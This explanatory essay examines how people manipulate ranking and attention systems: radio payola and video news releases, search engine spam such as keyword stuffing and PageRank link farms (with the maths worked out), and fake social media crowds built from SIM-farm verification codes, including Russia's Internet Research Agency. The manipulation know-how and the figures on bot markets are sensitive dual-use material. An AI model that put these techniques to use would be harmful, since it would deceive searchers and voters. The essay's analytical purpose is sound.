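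Record companies could also use independent promoters, contractors who promote songs to radio stations for a fee. *The FCC's Anti-Payola Enforcement* (Reidel, 2010) lists both promoters and record companies among those who pay for airplay. The 1960 law covers promoters because it applies to anyone who pays. But a record company can pay its promoter an ordinary fee without asking what he does with it, and an investigator would then have to prove what the company knew.

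The next big cases concerned companies more than individual disc jockeys. In 2005 New York's attorney general reached a settlement with the record company Sony BMG. In 2007 the FCC settled with four large U.S. radio groups, CBS Radio, Citadel, Clear Channel and Entercom, which paid a combined $12.5 million. According to radioinfo's *Broadcasters pay $12.5 million to resolve possible "payola" violations*, the settlements closed investigations into whether the groups had taken cash or other valuables from record companies for undisclosed airplay. The settlements did not determine whether the groups had done so.

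The four groups agreed to limit gifts and concert tickets from record companies, train their programming staff and appoint compliance officers. By 2010, similar agreements with federal and New York officials covered more than a thousand stations. Many of these agreements also required stations to play a minimum number of songs by local and independent artists. Reidel, a critic of the campaign, thinks the companies may have settled on favourable terms, since the charges could have cost them their licences. In 1960 Congress had mainly wanted to stop employees from hiding payments from their stations, but that did little good if the station's owner was taking the money.

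### Ready-made news

When a lobby gives a broadcaster free material, there is no payment to the broadcaster to discover. In 1958, while a Senate committee investigated a long strike at Kohler, a maker of plumbing fixtures, the National Association of Manufacturers paid a Washington television station to film hour-long daily summaries of the hearings. It offered them to other stations for $475, then gave them away when the stations declined to pay. The script that came with them credited the Washington station and did not mention the association. Some stations never dealt with the association. One in Fargo, North Dakota, got the film from a Minneapolis station and passed it on to others in the state.

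The FCC ruled that free film counted as payment and that even the stations at the end of the chain should have asked where it came from. It dealt with at least 28 stations, but the only penalty was a note in each station's file for its next licence renewal.

By the 2000s public relations firms were routinely supplying such film as video news releases, short publicity films made to look like news reports, often with a publicist in the reporter's role. The firm tells the station who paid for the film, but at that time the film usually didn't name the sponsor. In 2005 the president of the Radio-Television News Directors Association said that video news releases on the air were "kind of like the Loch Ness Monster", much discussed but seldom seen.

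For *Fake TV News*, a report by the Center for Media and Democracy, a campaign group, Farsetta and Price (2006) followed 36 video news releases for ten months. They found that 77 stations had used the releases, or interviews tied to them, a total of 98 times. Eighty-seven of these uses were broadcasts of the releases themselves, and the rest were satellite interviews whose subject the client had set. The clients included General Motors, Intel and Pfizer. No station named the client to its viewers, though two partly disclosed where the material came from.

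In 31 of the 87 broadcasts, the station ran the whole film. In all but seven of the 87, it added no footage or reporting of its own. In more than 60 per cent of the broadcasts, a local anchor or reporter re-read the publicist's narration. Three stations cut the safety warnings from a film about a new prescription skin cream. A station in Indiana introduced a film made for General Motors as coming from "FOX's Andrew Schmertz", who was in fact a publicist at Medialink Worldwide, a public relations firm.

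Farsetta and Price were campaigning for compulsory labels and filed a complaint with the FCC on the day they published. But their evidence is easy to check because they posted the original films next to recordings of the broadcasts.

The follow-up report, *Still Not the News* (Farsetta and Price, 2006), tracked 109 releases between April and October 2006 and found that 33 had aired, on 46 stations. That rate of about three in ten may not hold for the roughly 5,000 releases that public relations firms sent out in that half-year, because the researchers chose which ones to track. Of 54 broadcasts, 48 gave viewers no sign of the source. Ten of the stations had also appeared in the first report, and only two of those ten now disclosed anything.

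One public relations firm, D S Simon, had begun to put the client's name into the film and the narration. Of the 15 newscasts that used these labelled films, 12 removed the labels. Human error, which many stations had blamed after the first report, is a poor explanation for cutting out a label. More stations were now re-recording the narration and adding other footage, which could mean that their journalists were doing more work on the films or disguising them better.

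The FCC wrote to all 77 stations in August 2006. The news directors' association objected that the agency should not question newsrooms' editorial decisions. It also argued that the rules didn't apply when a station received no money and the subject was not political or of public importance, according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2006). The Fox-owned station KMSP in Minneapolis later argued that using a video news release was no different from using a press release, according to Next TV's *FCC Fines Fox $4,000 Over 2006 Video News Release*. The comparison has some force, since newspapers print rewritten press releases every day and are not subject to the broadcasting rules.

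The FCC's answer depended on how prominently the film showed the product. One example that Congress had approved in 1960 was a travel film that a bus company gives to a station. The station need not name the company if its bus passes briefly through a view of a highway, but it must if the bus appears more than the subject requires. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2011) applied this standard to WMGM, a New Jersey station that had broadcast a report on 18 October 2006 about treating colds. The report showed the cold remedy Zicam in four different shots, and a doctor recommended it by name. No other brand appeared. Zicam's maker had paid for the film, but the station told viewers only that a local hospital sponsored its health segment. A viewer who noticed that announcement would have had less reason to suspect another sponsor.

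The penalty was $4,000, the FCC's standard amount for this violation, although the maximum was $32,500. The notice came more than four years after the broadcast. KMSP received the same penalty for a June 2006 report on convertibles that showed only General Motors cars. The FCC confirmed it in July 2011, according to DWT's *FCC Confirms $4000 Fine For Televising Video News Release Without Sponsorship ID* (2011). The only earlier result of the complaints was a proposed $20,000 fine for the cable company Comcast in 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC takes belated action on 'fake news'*. The three penalties total $28,000, or less than $200 for each of the 152 uses that Farsetta and Price documented.

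Even so, WMGM's manager told the Los Angeles Times that his station had stopped broadcasting video news releases. He was surprised to be singled out when so many other stations had escaped punishment, so the risk of an unexpected public penalty may have mattered more to him than the money.

### Should payola be legal?

The best-known defence of hidden payment for airplay is the economist Ronald Coase's *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting* (1979). As Reidel summarises it, airplay is valuable because it helps to sell records and concert tickets. Airtime is limited, and charging for it gives it to whoever values it most. A record company will pay more to promote a record it expects to sell than one it expects to flop, so its money should favour records that people want.

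Maloney, whose notes build on Coase, adds that a disc jockey can't keep playing bad records for long, because his listeners will leave and the companies will stop paying him. He also points out that the four biggest record companies had 78 per cent of the top-ten hits between 1948 and 1955 but only 34 per cent in 1959. Small companies selling rock and roll did well while payola flourished. Payola may have helped them get past the established companies, or listeners may have preferred their music, and the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

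Reidel rejects the usual objection to payola, which is that it deceives listeners into thinking the station chose a song for its quality or popularity. He argues that they would be wrong about that anyway, because a commercial station picks songs that attract the people its advertisers want to reach. He illustrates this with an invented town that has one station, two listeners and one advertiser, McDonald's. The station has time for one song, either Taylor Swift's "Fearless" or Barbra Streisand's "Evergreen". McDonald's will pay $10 for an advertisement alongside "Fearless", whose fans eat more burgers, and nothing for one alongside "Evergreen". Whichever singer the station chooses gets a $5 fee. Airplay would also bring Streisand $20 in download sales, but Swift only $1. After subtracting what the songs cost to make, the gains and losses are as follows.

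| | Station plays "Fearless" | Station plays "Evergreen" |
|---|---|---|
| Station | $5 | −$5 |
| McDonald's | $0 | $0 |
| Two singers | −$1 | $18 |
| Two listeners | $15 | $16 |
| Total | $19 | $29 |

Without payola, the station plays "Fearless", although everyone would be better off overall with "Evergreen". If payments are allowed, Streisand can offer up to $25, while Swift and McDonald's can together offer at most $16, so the station switches to "Evergreen".

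The example shows that a ban on payment can lead to a worse choice, but listeners gain only $1 from the switch, and most of the rest of the gain goes to Streisand. If the listener who prefers "Evergreen" valued it at $5 instead of $10, the station would still play it, because Streisand's offer depends on her sales, and the two listeners would lose $4 between them. Payola serves listeners only as far as sales follow what they enjoy hearing. Reidel thinks sales are a good guide to that, which is plausible for songs.

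His reply to the deception objection is less convincing. Listeners can hear the advertisements and may well guess that the station wants to please the advertisers, but they can't detect a secret payment. Similarly, the user of an AI assistant can't tell that an unmarked recommendation is an advertisement.

Coase's market for airplay also doesn't need secrecy, since the law allows a station to sell airplay if it announces the payment. Reidel objects that announcements make paid airplay more expensive and less effective as advertising, partly because they use up airtime and partly because they carry a stigma. But if an announcement also makes listeners think less of the song, then a company that pays secretly is paying for listeners to believe, wrongly, that nobody paid.

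How much that belief matters depends on what the station broadcasts. Maloney compares disc jockeys with doctors who take money from drug companies. People soon know whether they like a song, he notes, but may never know whether a drug was the right one. A video news release about a medicine is much closer to the doctor's case. Someone who heard a dull record because of payola lost three minutes at most and could change the station. Someone who bought Zicam after watching WMGM's report would probably have recovered from the cold anyway, and could not tell whether the zinc had helped.

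## Search engines: manufacturing the signals that rank a page

A search engine collects copies of web pages, and when someone types a query, its software ranks the matching pages by features it can measure, mainly the words on each page and the links that point to it. A page's owner controls the words completely and can often arrange the links. The software couldn't be bribed, but manipulators could influence its rankings by publishing whatever it counted, without having to impersonate a sender or pay an insider.

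*Ranking Billions of Web Pages Using Diodes* describes commercial sites competing fiercely for the first page of search results, with millions of dollars of potential revenue at stake. Many of these sites make their money through affiliate marketing, taking a commission when a reader follows a link to a shop and buys something. The competition supports the search engine optimisation (SEO) industry, which changes web pages, or the links to them, so that search engines rank the pages higher. Much of this work is honest, such as giving a page a title that matches its subject. But some firms also sell links in bulk, and a client who pays for "better rankings" may not know which service it has bought.

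*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2004) defines web spamming as actions intended to mislead search engines into ranking some pages higher than they deserve. It is hard to judge what rank a page deserves, because nobody has a list of the correct rankings. Google mostly avoids this problem by basing its rules on whether someone made a page or link mainly for readers or mainly for the ranking software.

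### Counting words

Early search engines relied heavily on the words on each page. A simple version counts how often each word of the query appears on a page, multiplies each count by a weight that is larger for rarer words, and adds up the results. A common weight is the logarithm of the number of pages on the web divided by the number that contain the word. If the query is "cheap ringtones", half of all pages contain "cheap", and one in 10,000 contains "ringtones", the weights in base 10 are about 0.3 and 4. A page that uses "cheap" once and "ringtones" five times scores 20.3, while a page that only repeats "ringtones" 500 times scores 2,000.

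Filling a page with such repetitions, known as keyword stuffing, makes it tiresome to read, so manipulators hid the extra words, for instance in white text on a white background. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a pornography site that adds thousands of invisible keywords to its home page to attract people searching for other subjects.

If a search engine limits how much repetition counts, manipulators gain more by making more pages than by making longer ones. Many engines gave extra weight to words in a site's host name, the part of a web address that identifies the site. One computer could serve thousands of host names, each naming a different camera model and a lens case for it.

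### PageRank

Google's founders wanted evidence that a page's owner couldn't simply type. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) proposed scoring each page by the links it receives from other pages, and giving more weight to links from pages that themselves score highly. The score of a page p is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over every page q that links to p)

N is the number of pages on the web and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The damping factor d is usually 0.85, so each page divides 85 per cent of its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page also receives a fixed 0.15/N. A page's score is the share of time a surfer would spend there if they clicked on links at random and, 15 per cent of the time, jumped to a random page on the web instead. If every page contains at least one link, the scores add up to 1 and the average score is 1/N.

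Links seemed hard to fake because they had to come from other people's pages, and a link from an obscure page was worth very little. A page with average PageRank and ten links passes only 0.085/N to each page it links to, where N is the number of pages on the web. Gyöngyi and colleagues recall that people originally considered PageRank highly resilient to spam, because it measures importance across the whole web and a few local link changes barely affect it. *Link Analysis* (2011), a textbook chapter, still described PageRank as "not easy to fool".

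The weak point is the fixed 0.15/N. A page gets it merely for existing, and a manipulator can create thousands of pages.

### A link farm

Suppose a manipulator wants to promote one target page and creates k helper pages. Every helper links only to the target, and the target links only to the helpers. Call the target's score T and each helper's score H. The formula gives:

H = 0.15/N + 0.85 × T/k

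T = 0.15/N + 0.85 × k × H

Substituting the first line into the second gives T = 0.15/N + 0.1275k/N + 0.7225T, and solving for T gives:

T = 0.46k/N + 0.54/N

With 1,000 helpers, the target scores about 460/N, or 460 times the average page. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) derives the same result for any damping factor d and number of helpers k, (dk + 1)/((1 + d)N), and shows that no other arrangement of links within a single farm gives the target a higher score. The farm concentrates score without creating any. Its 1,001 pages have a combined score of 1,001/N, the same as 1,001 average pages, but the target holds 46 per cent of it.

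The farm also magnifies links from outside. When such a link adds to the target's score, the target passes 85 per cent of the addition to the helpers, which pass 85 per cent of what they receive back to the target, so 72 per cent of the original amount returns. Then 72 per cent of that returns, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.7225 + 0.7225² + … = 1/(1 − 0.7225), or about 3.6 times the original amount. According to the slides that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina presented with the paper, linking back to the helpers multiplies the target's whole score by 3.6, including the part that the farm itself supplies.

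Two manipulators can do better by cooperating. If their targets link only to each other, and no longer to the helpers, less of the score leaks back to pages that nobody needs to find. The formulas give these results:

| Arrangement, with 1,000 helpers per target | Target's score, in multiples of the average | Helpers per target needed to score 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers link to the target, which doesn't link back | 128 | About 3,600 |
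| Target and helpers link to each other | 460 | 1,000 |
| Two farms whose targets link only to each other | 851 | 540 |

A score of 460 is far from the top. When Gyöngyi and colleagues scored 31 million sites, the 86 highest held 5 per cent of the total, or about 18,000 times the average each. A farm would need some 39,000 sites to match them. But search engines combine PageRank with other evidence, including the words on the page, so the target has to beat only the pages that match the same query, and for a narrow query most of those will be obscure.

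In the trade press, Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* objected that good link spammers no longer connected their pages to each other and just got links from as many pages as possible. That makes sense for a spammer who fears detection, because a farm of 1,000 pages with identical scores and identical links is easy to spot. A set of 3,600 scattered pages that never receive a link back is less conspicuous, and the extra 2,600 pages cost little.

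### Trusting a few sites first

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, gives PageRank's fixed share only to a small set of reputable sites, called seeds, that an expert picks. Their score then flows along links as in PageRank and shrinks with each step. The method assumes that good sites rarely link to bad ones.

This would leave an isolated link farm with nothing to concentrate on its target, because its pages would no longer receive a share just for existing. The multiplier would remain, so if the target obtained one link from a site that the seeds lead to, the farm would still make that link worth 3.6 times as much.

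The researchers tested the idea on the AltaVista search engine's index from August 2003. They examined 1,250 candidate sites and accepted 178 as seeds, all run by an identifiable body such as a government agency, a university or a company. Gyöngyi then judged a separate sample of 1,000 sites by hand. Of the 748 that were usable, 135 were spam. To compare the two methods, the researchers divided the ranking into 20 groups, each holding 5 per cent of the total PageRank. Under PageRank, almost 20 per cent of the sampled sites in the second-highest group were spam, as were about half of those in the ninth and tenth. Under TrustRank, the top five groups contained almost none. One weakness is that an inventor of the method was the only judge, though he first learned from a search company's spam experts how they worked.

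More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them a score of zero. A new honest site with no links yet scores the same as an isolated link farm. The resulting false positives, honest sites treated as manipulative, would mostly be new sites.

The obvious next step for manipulators was to get links from reputable sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues had already seen them do this by posting links on unmoderated message boards and by building "honey pots". These sites offered something useful, such as copies of technical manuals, to attract honest links, and contained hidden links to spam. Some manipulators copied an entire volunteer-run web directory, which put so many spam sites among the best-connected seed candidates that the researchers had to filter them out first.

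### Paying for links

Manipulators also used blogs, where anyone could leave a comment containing a link. In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN agreed to support "nofollow", a label in a page's code for links that search engines shouldn't count as recommendations. Blogging software soon added it to links in comments automatically. Honest commenters' links stopped counting too, but comment spam continued because programs can post it with almost no effort, some blogs didn't use the label, and some readers click on links anyway. Google still lists forum comments with optimised links among its examples of link spam.

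A link inside an article counted for more in search rankings than one in a comment, and site owners would sell links in their articles. Google's rules allow paid links if they are labeled "nofollow" or "sponsored" to protect the ranking. The 1960 payola law similarly allowed paid airplay if the station announced the payment. Listeners heard that announcement, but readers never see Google's label because it is in the page's code.

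In the 2010 holiday season the American department store J.C. Penney ranked at or near the top of Google's results for "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". For *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (2011), David Segal of *The New York Times* consulted an SEO specialist, who found 2,015 pages with links such as "casual dresses" that led to Penney. Many were on sites unconnected with clothing. The company denied authorising the links and dismissed its SEO firm.

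After the newspaper presented its evidence, Google applied a manual penalty, a demotion that staff impose on a particular site. Penney's average position for 59 search terms fell from 1.3 on 1 February 2011 to 52 on 10 February. Google had caught Penney breaking its rules three times before, yet its software had missed a scheme that one specialist could uncover from outside the company. A manual penalty works quickly and does not require new software, but someone has to notice the scheme first. Penney's penalty also left the owners of the 2,015 pages free to sell links to other customers.

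### Panda and Penguin

Meanwhile, publishers had found they didn't need fake links if they produced enough pages. "Content farms" looked up what people were searching for and paid freelancers small sums to write an article for each query. The articles were original and contained the search terms, so they got past rules against copying and keyword stuffing.

Google released the update later known as Panda on 24 February 2011 and said it noticeably affected 11.8 per cent of queries. Two Google engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, told Steven Levy of *Wired* that the company had first asked outside raters questions about a set of sites, such as whether they would trust each one with their credit card. Its engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the sites the raters trusted from those they didn't. Software could check the whole web for those features, but they were only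 substitutes for trustworthiness, and a publisher could copy them.

Panda judged whole sites, so bad articles lowered the ranking of good ones on the same site. HubPages, where anyone could publish, lost much of its search traffic. In July 2011 its chief executive told *The Wall Street Journal* that some authors' traffic had recovered after the company moved each author's articles to a separate subdomain, a section with its own host name. The change helped authors whose work was good, but a publisher could also have used it to escape a poor reputation.

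Google's Penguin update of April 2012 targeted paid and artificial links, and Google said it affected about 3 per cent of English-language queries. Sites that had bought links now ranked lower because of them. Manipulators could therefore also try to lower a competitor's ranking by buying bad links to its site. Google maintained that this seldom worked, but in October 2012 it introduced a tool that let site owners ask it to ignore particular links.

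Owners who had hired SEO firms in good faith also had to clean up the bad links, then wait for Google to recalculate Penguin's penalties. Google did this only occasionally, and nearly two years passed between the updates of October 2014 and September 2016. From then on, Penguin ran continuously and mostly ignored bad links instead of demoting the whole site. This was fairer to these owners, but it also made buying links less risky, because a buyer who was caught now usually lost only the money spent on the links.

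Link sellers moved to placing links where they looked more like honest recommendations, including in guest articles on real blogs. Others bought expired domains, web addresses that their owners had let lapse, because other sites still linked to them. Google gives the example of casino content on a domain that once belonged to an elementary school.

### Renting a reputable name

In March 2024 Google announced rules against three practices, including one on expired domains and one on "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. By then a language model could write such pages in seconds. The rule on scaled content applies however the pages are made, so Google doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote them, but it does have to judge why someone published them. Google expected its new rules and ranking changes to cut low-quality, unoriginal material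 in its results by 40 per cent. It later reported a 45 per cent cut but didn't publish the measurements.

The third rule addressed parasite SEO, in which a manipulator publishes on an established site to benefit from its reputation. Google generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain, so a "best casinos" page on a medical site starts with the reputation of the site's medical articles. The site's owner gets a share of the income, and the manipulator doesn't need a link farm.

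At first the rule targeted material that the host site hardly supervised, so publishers could avoid it by showing that they were involved, through licensing deals, part-ownership or an editor's approval. In November 2024 Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) closed this loophole by stating that no amount of involvement by the host changed the nature of the practice. Google also anticipated displacement, in which manipulators move to another method or venue instead of stopping. Moving penalised pages to another section of the same site could bring a wider penalty, and moving them to another reputable site could put that site in violation. Moving them to a new domain with no reputation was far less likely to cause problems.

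Publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary sources of income for a news organisation. On 12 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. The act requires very large online platforms to treat businesses that depend on them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and a breach can cost a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission said Google's policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", as JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) reports. Google offered concessions in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026).

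Since 30 August 2026, manual penalties under this rule have had no effect on searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site there, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits. Because the searcher's location determines whether the penalty applies, a penalty on a British newspaper's coupon pages can lower their ranking in London but not in Paris.

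The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Reuters that he welcomed "the repeal of this policy". Google says the policy stands and that only its enforcement in Europe has changed. Neither description covers Google's revised guidance, which applies worldwide. Under that guidance, material counts as fully part of the host's site if the host contributed enough input and editorial oversight, so the involvement that Google dismissed in 2024 now matters a great deal. The guidance would probably spare a coupon section that the publisher curates and takes responsibility for, but not an unsigned article about cannabis oil that a business magazine had copied from a marketplace and linked from none of its menus.

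Separation looks like the better remedy in principle, because it removes the borrowed reputation and leaves the page to compete with others of its kind. But it is slower, and Google says it won't always separate such pages. Google also says a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's advantages, and that delay may be long enough for a manipulator who needs only a few profitable weeks. Google's general spam rules, which since 2026 also cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, still apply in Europe.

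### Has the spam gone down?

Google announces its updates and sometimes publishes a percentage for their effect, but outsiders rarely have search results collected over time to check its claims against. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues ran 7,392 product-review queries, such as "best headphones", on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo repeatedly for a year. For comparison, they ran their own basic search system on ClueWeb22, a large research collection of web pages, to show what the web contained before commercial ranking selected from it.

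Only a small share of the product reviews in that collection used affiliate links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages with more affiliate links tended to have simpler, more repetitive text. All three engines failed to keep large affiliate spam campaigns out of their results. Google's updates reduced the spam only temporarily, and text quality gradually declined on all three engines over the year.

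Google replied that the study covered only product reviews, which is a fair objection and limits what the study can prove. Affiliate sites make their money from product searches, so those searches should show more spam than a search for a bus timetable. Affiliate links are not in themselves a sign of deception either, and the researchers found it increasingly hard to distinguish ordinary commercial writing from spam.

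Mass-produced text has since become much more common. Graphite, an SEO firm, used AI-detection software on a sample of English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It reported in October 2025 that new AI-written articles had overtaken new human-written ones in November 2024, and that their share had then levelled off at about half. Yet people wrote 86 per cent of the articles it found ranking in Google Search. Neither figure measures spam, because detection software makes mistakes and a machine-written article may be useful. But they suggest that publishing text in bulk gives a publisher far less than a proportionate share of search results. Google has also kept running spam updates. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2025), the one that began on 26 August 2025 covered all languages, and sites it hits can take many months to recover.

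### Honest sites that disappeared

That delay matters most to sites that did nothing wrong. In February 2024 HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, published *How Google is killing independent sites like ours*, complaining that large magazines outranked it with recommendations for products they showed little sign of having tested. In May, after another broad ranking update, it reported that it had lost 91 per cent of its search traffic. Google had not penalised the site, so it had nothing to appeal.

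This is the owners' account, and no site has a right to a particular position, but it shows how a defence can reward the wrong people. An update that gives more weight to a site's overall reputation hurts anonymous spam, but it also hurts small specialists and lets well-known sites charge more for renting out their names. HouseFresh published its complaint a few weeks before Google announced its rule against such renting.

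A wrongly penalised site receives a notice, but a site that loses ranking in a general update has to guess why, and consultants sell explanations. Google can't easily give reasons, because an exact explanation would help manipulators just as much. It has promised European sites under the new reputation rule quicker, more detailed answers and access to mediation.

### Data voids

All these defences depend on there being good pages that spam is pushing down, but for some queries hardly any exist. *Data Voids* (2018), by Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd, uses its title term for such queries. Whoever publishes on one first can dominate the results without fake links.

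One of their examples is Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas. Hardly anybody searched for it before 5 November 2017, when a gunman killed more than two dozen people in a church there. Searches surged before reporters had established much about him. People on the far right used Twitter and Reddit to spread the false claim that he belonged to antifa, the left-wing anti-fascist movement, expecting searchers and journalists to find it. *Newsweek* then reported the rumour under a headline attributing the claim to far-right media. Google's results cut off the end of the long headline, so searchers saw only the accusation.

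Breaking news creates a void that reporters fill within hours or days. Manipulators can also create one by inventing a phrase and encouraging people to search for it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Kevin Aslett and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people who searched online to check a false news article became more likely to believe it, by about 19 per cent in one experiment. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". People who searched for that phrase were much more likely to find unreliable sites than people who searched for the famine without the word "engineered".

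Since 2021 Google has shown a notice on some breaking stories saying that results are changing quickly and that reliable sources may take time to appear. This notice suits a case like Sutherland Springs. Waiting helps less when a manipulator coined the search phrase, because reputable writers have no reason to use it and may never publish a page that contains it.

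## Social feeds: manufacturing the crowd

A search engine counts links, so manipulators built pages to carry them. The software that chooses which posts each user sees on Facebook, X or TikTok gives more weight to what people do with a post, such as liking it, sharing it or replying, so manipulators need people, or accounts that pass for people, to influence a feed.

### How a like becomes reach

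Under engagement ranking, a feed's software typically estimates how likely a user is to like each post, share it, reply to it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a fixed weight for that action, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. In spring 2023 Twitter, later renamed X, published its weights. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, while a report to the moderators counted minus 369.

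Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph, a 1 per cent chance of reposting it and a 1 per cent chance of replying. The photograph scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.135, or 0.195. An infuriating political post with a 2 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a repost and a 5 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.695. Under these weights, a post that people argue about scores much higher than one that they like. But a 0.1 per cent chance that the user will report the political post cuts its score by 0.369, or about half.

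Fake accounts distort the software's estimates of how users will react to a new post, which are based partly on how earlier viewers reacted. If fifty fake accounts reply within minutes, the post looks likely to provoke replies, and the feed may show it to more real users. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes operators inflating engagement in this way to "trigger algorithmic visibility". Real users also see the engagement counts and may conclude that many people agree. One operation that OpenAI exposed wrote both posts and the comments replying to them, according to WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

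Manipulators can also use fake crowds to suppress information, which takes many accounts but no persuasive personas. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Chinese operators who reported dissidents' accounts for invented violations. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the Chinese government flooded X's search results with pornography during political unrest to keep its citizens from finding current news (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*).

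### The supply chain

Platforms try to limit fake accounts by texting a code to each new user's phone number. Vendors get round this by receiving codes on "SIM farms", banks of thousands of SIM cards, and selling each code individually. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in 2025, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The averages below, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, mostly cover the year to July 2025.

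| One verification code for | Average price |
|---|---|
| A number in Japan | $4.93 |
| A number in Australia | $3.24 |
| A number in the United States | $0.26 |
| A number in the United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| A number in Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| TikTok or LinkedIn, worldwide | $0.11 |
| X or Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |

At the average price for X, codes for 200,000 accounts would cost about $20,000, not counting failed attempts. In tests on fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. Much of the difference came from the kind of phone number. Cheap virtual numbers often carry data showing that they belong to a business messaging service, and many platforms block them, while a number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's.

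Phone numbers from Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. The researchers therefore think that regulating SIM cards would discourage manipulation. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties. By September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers, but they still sold other countries' numbers from Russia. A national rule can raise the price of a local number, but a manipulator who doesn't need a local number can buy one from another country.

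In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification code rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram. The need for local numbers may explain the difference. Telegram and WhatsApp display a phone number, and a foreign one would show that the account isn't local, whereas a Facebook account registered in Russia can discuss American politics without most users noticing. The researchers infer that influence campaigns were buying the codes, although the prices don't identify the buyers.

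Engagement is also for sale. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites research from 2022 and 2023 by a NATO-affiliated centre, which found that €10 could buy 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment cost 50 times as much as a like, presumably because somebody had to write it. Most of that writing is now done with language models. View counts are still easy to inflate. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated videos of film stars attacking Democrats, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

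Accounts with no history look suspicious, so operators build one up. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described a work report by a team that probably belonged to a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The team planned to start Facebook accounts with lifestyle posts, have them interact with one another, keep backup accounts and separate their activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination.

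Others use accounts that already exist. Bier said the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts, registered before he tightened X's sign-up rules. He offered no evidence, but if the number is even roughly right, stricter sign-up rules will take years to have much effect. In October 2026 Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found an account with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a Philippine culture blog but was posting pro-China and divisive American content. Graphika couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked the account or bought it (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). The hackers who took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 also gained an existing audience.

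An existing audience may matter more to a post's reach than its text. OpenAI found that a Russian operator had generated seven tweets from one prompt, and that different X accounts then posted six of them. One tweet drew more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another drew 57 from an account with 827. Six tweets are a tiny sample, and the accounts surely differed in other ways, but the texts came from the same batch, so the writing is unlikely to explain most of the gap in views.

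### The Internet Research Agency

The best-studied fake crowd was run by the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company with close ties to the Russian government, whose staff posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. Special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report attributed 3,814 Twitter accounts and 470 Facebook accounts to the agency. Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years. Twitter reported 288 million views of such posts in ten weeks, counting the same person again for each post. Mueller also found that American news organisations had quoted the agency's tweets as the reactions of real Americans, so some readers saw them in a newspaper.

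For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, asked them afterwards how they had voted, and collected the posts that could have appeared in their timelines. About 63 per cent had at least one post from the Internet Research Agency in their timeline, which suggests that some 32 million Americans did. But 1 per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent for 98 per cent. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents.

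In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about 4 posts a day from the agency, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. Most exposure to the agency's posts came through retweets by ordinary users, whose share reached 75 to 80 per cent by election day. One per cent of the agency's accounts produced 89 per cent of its posts that respondents could have seen.

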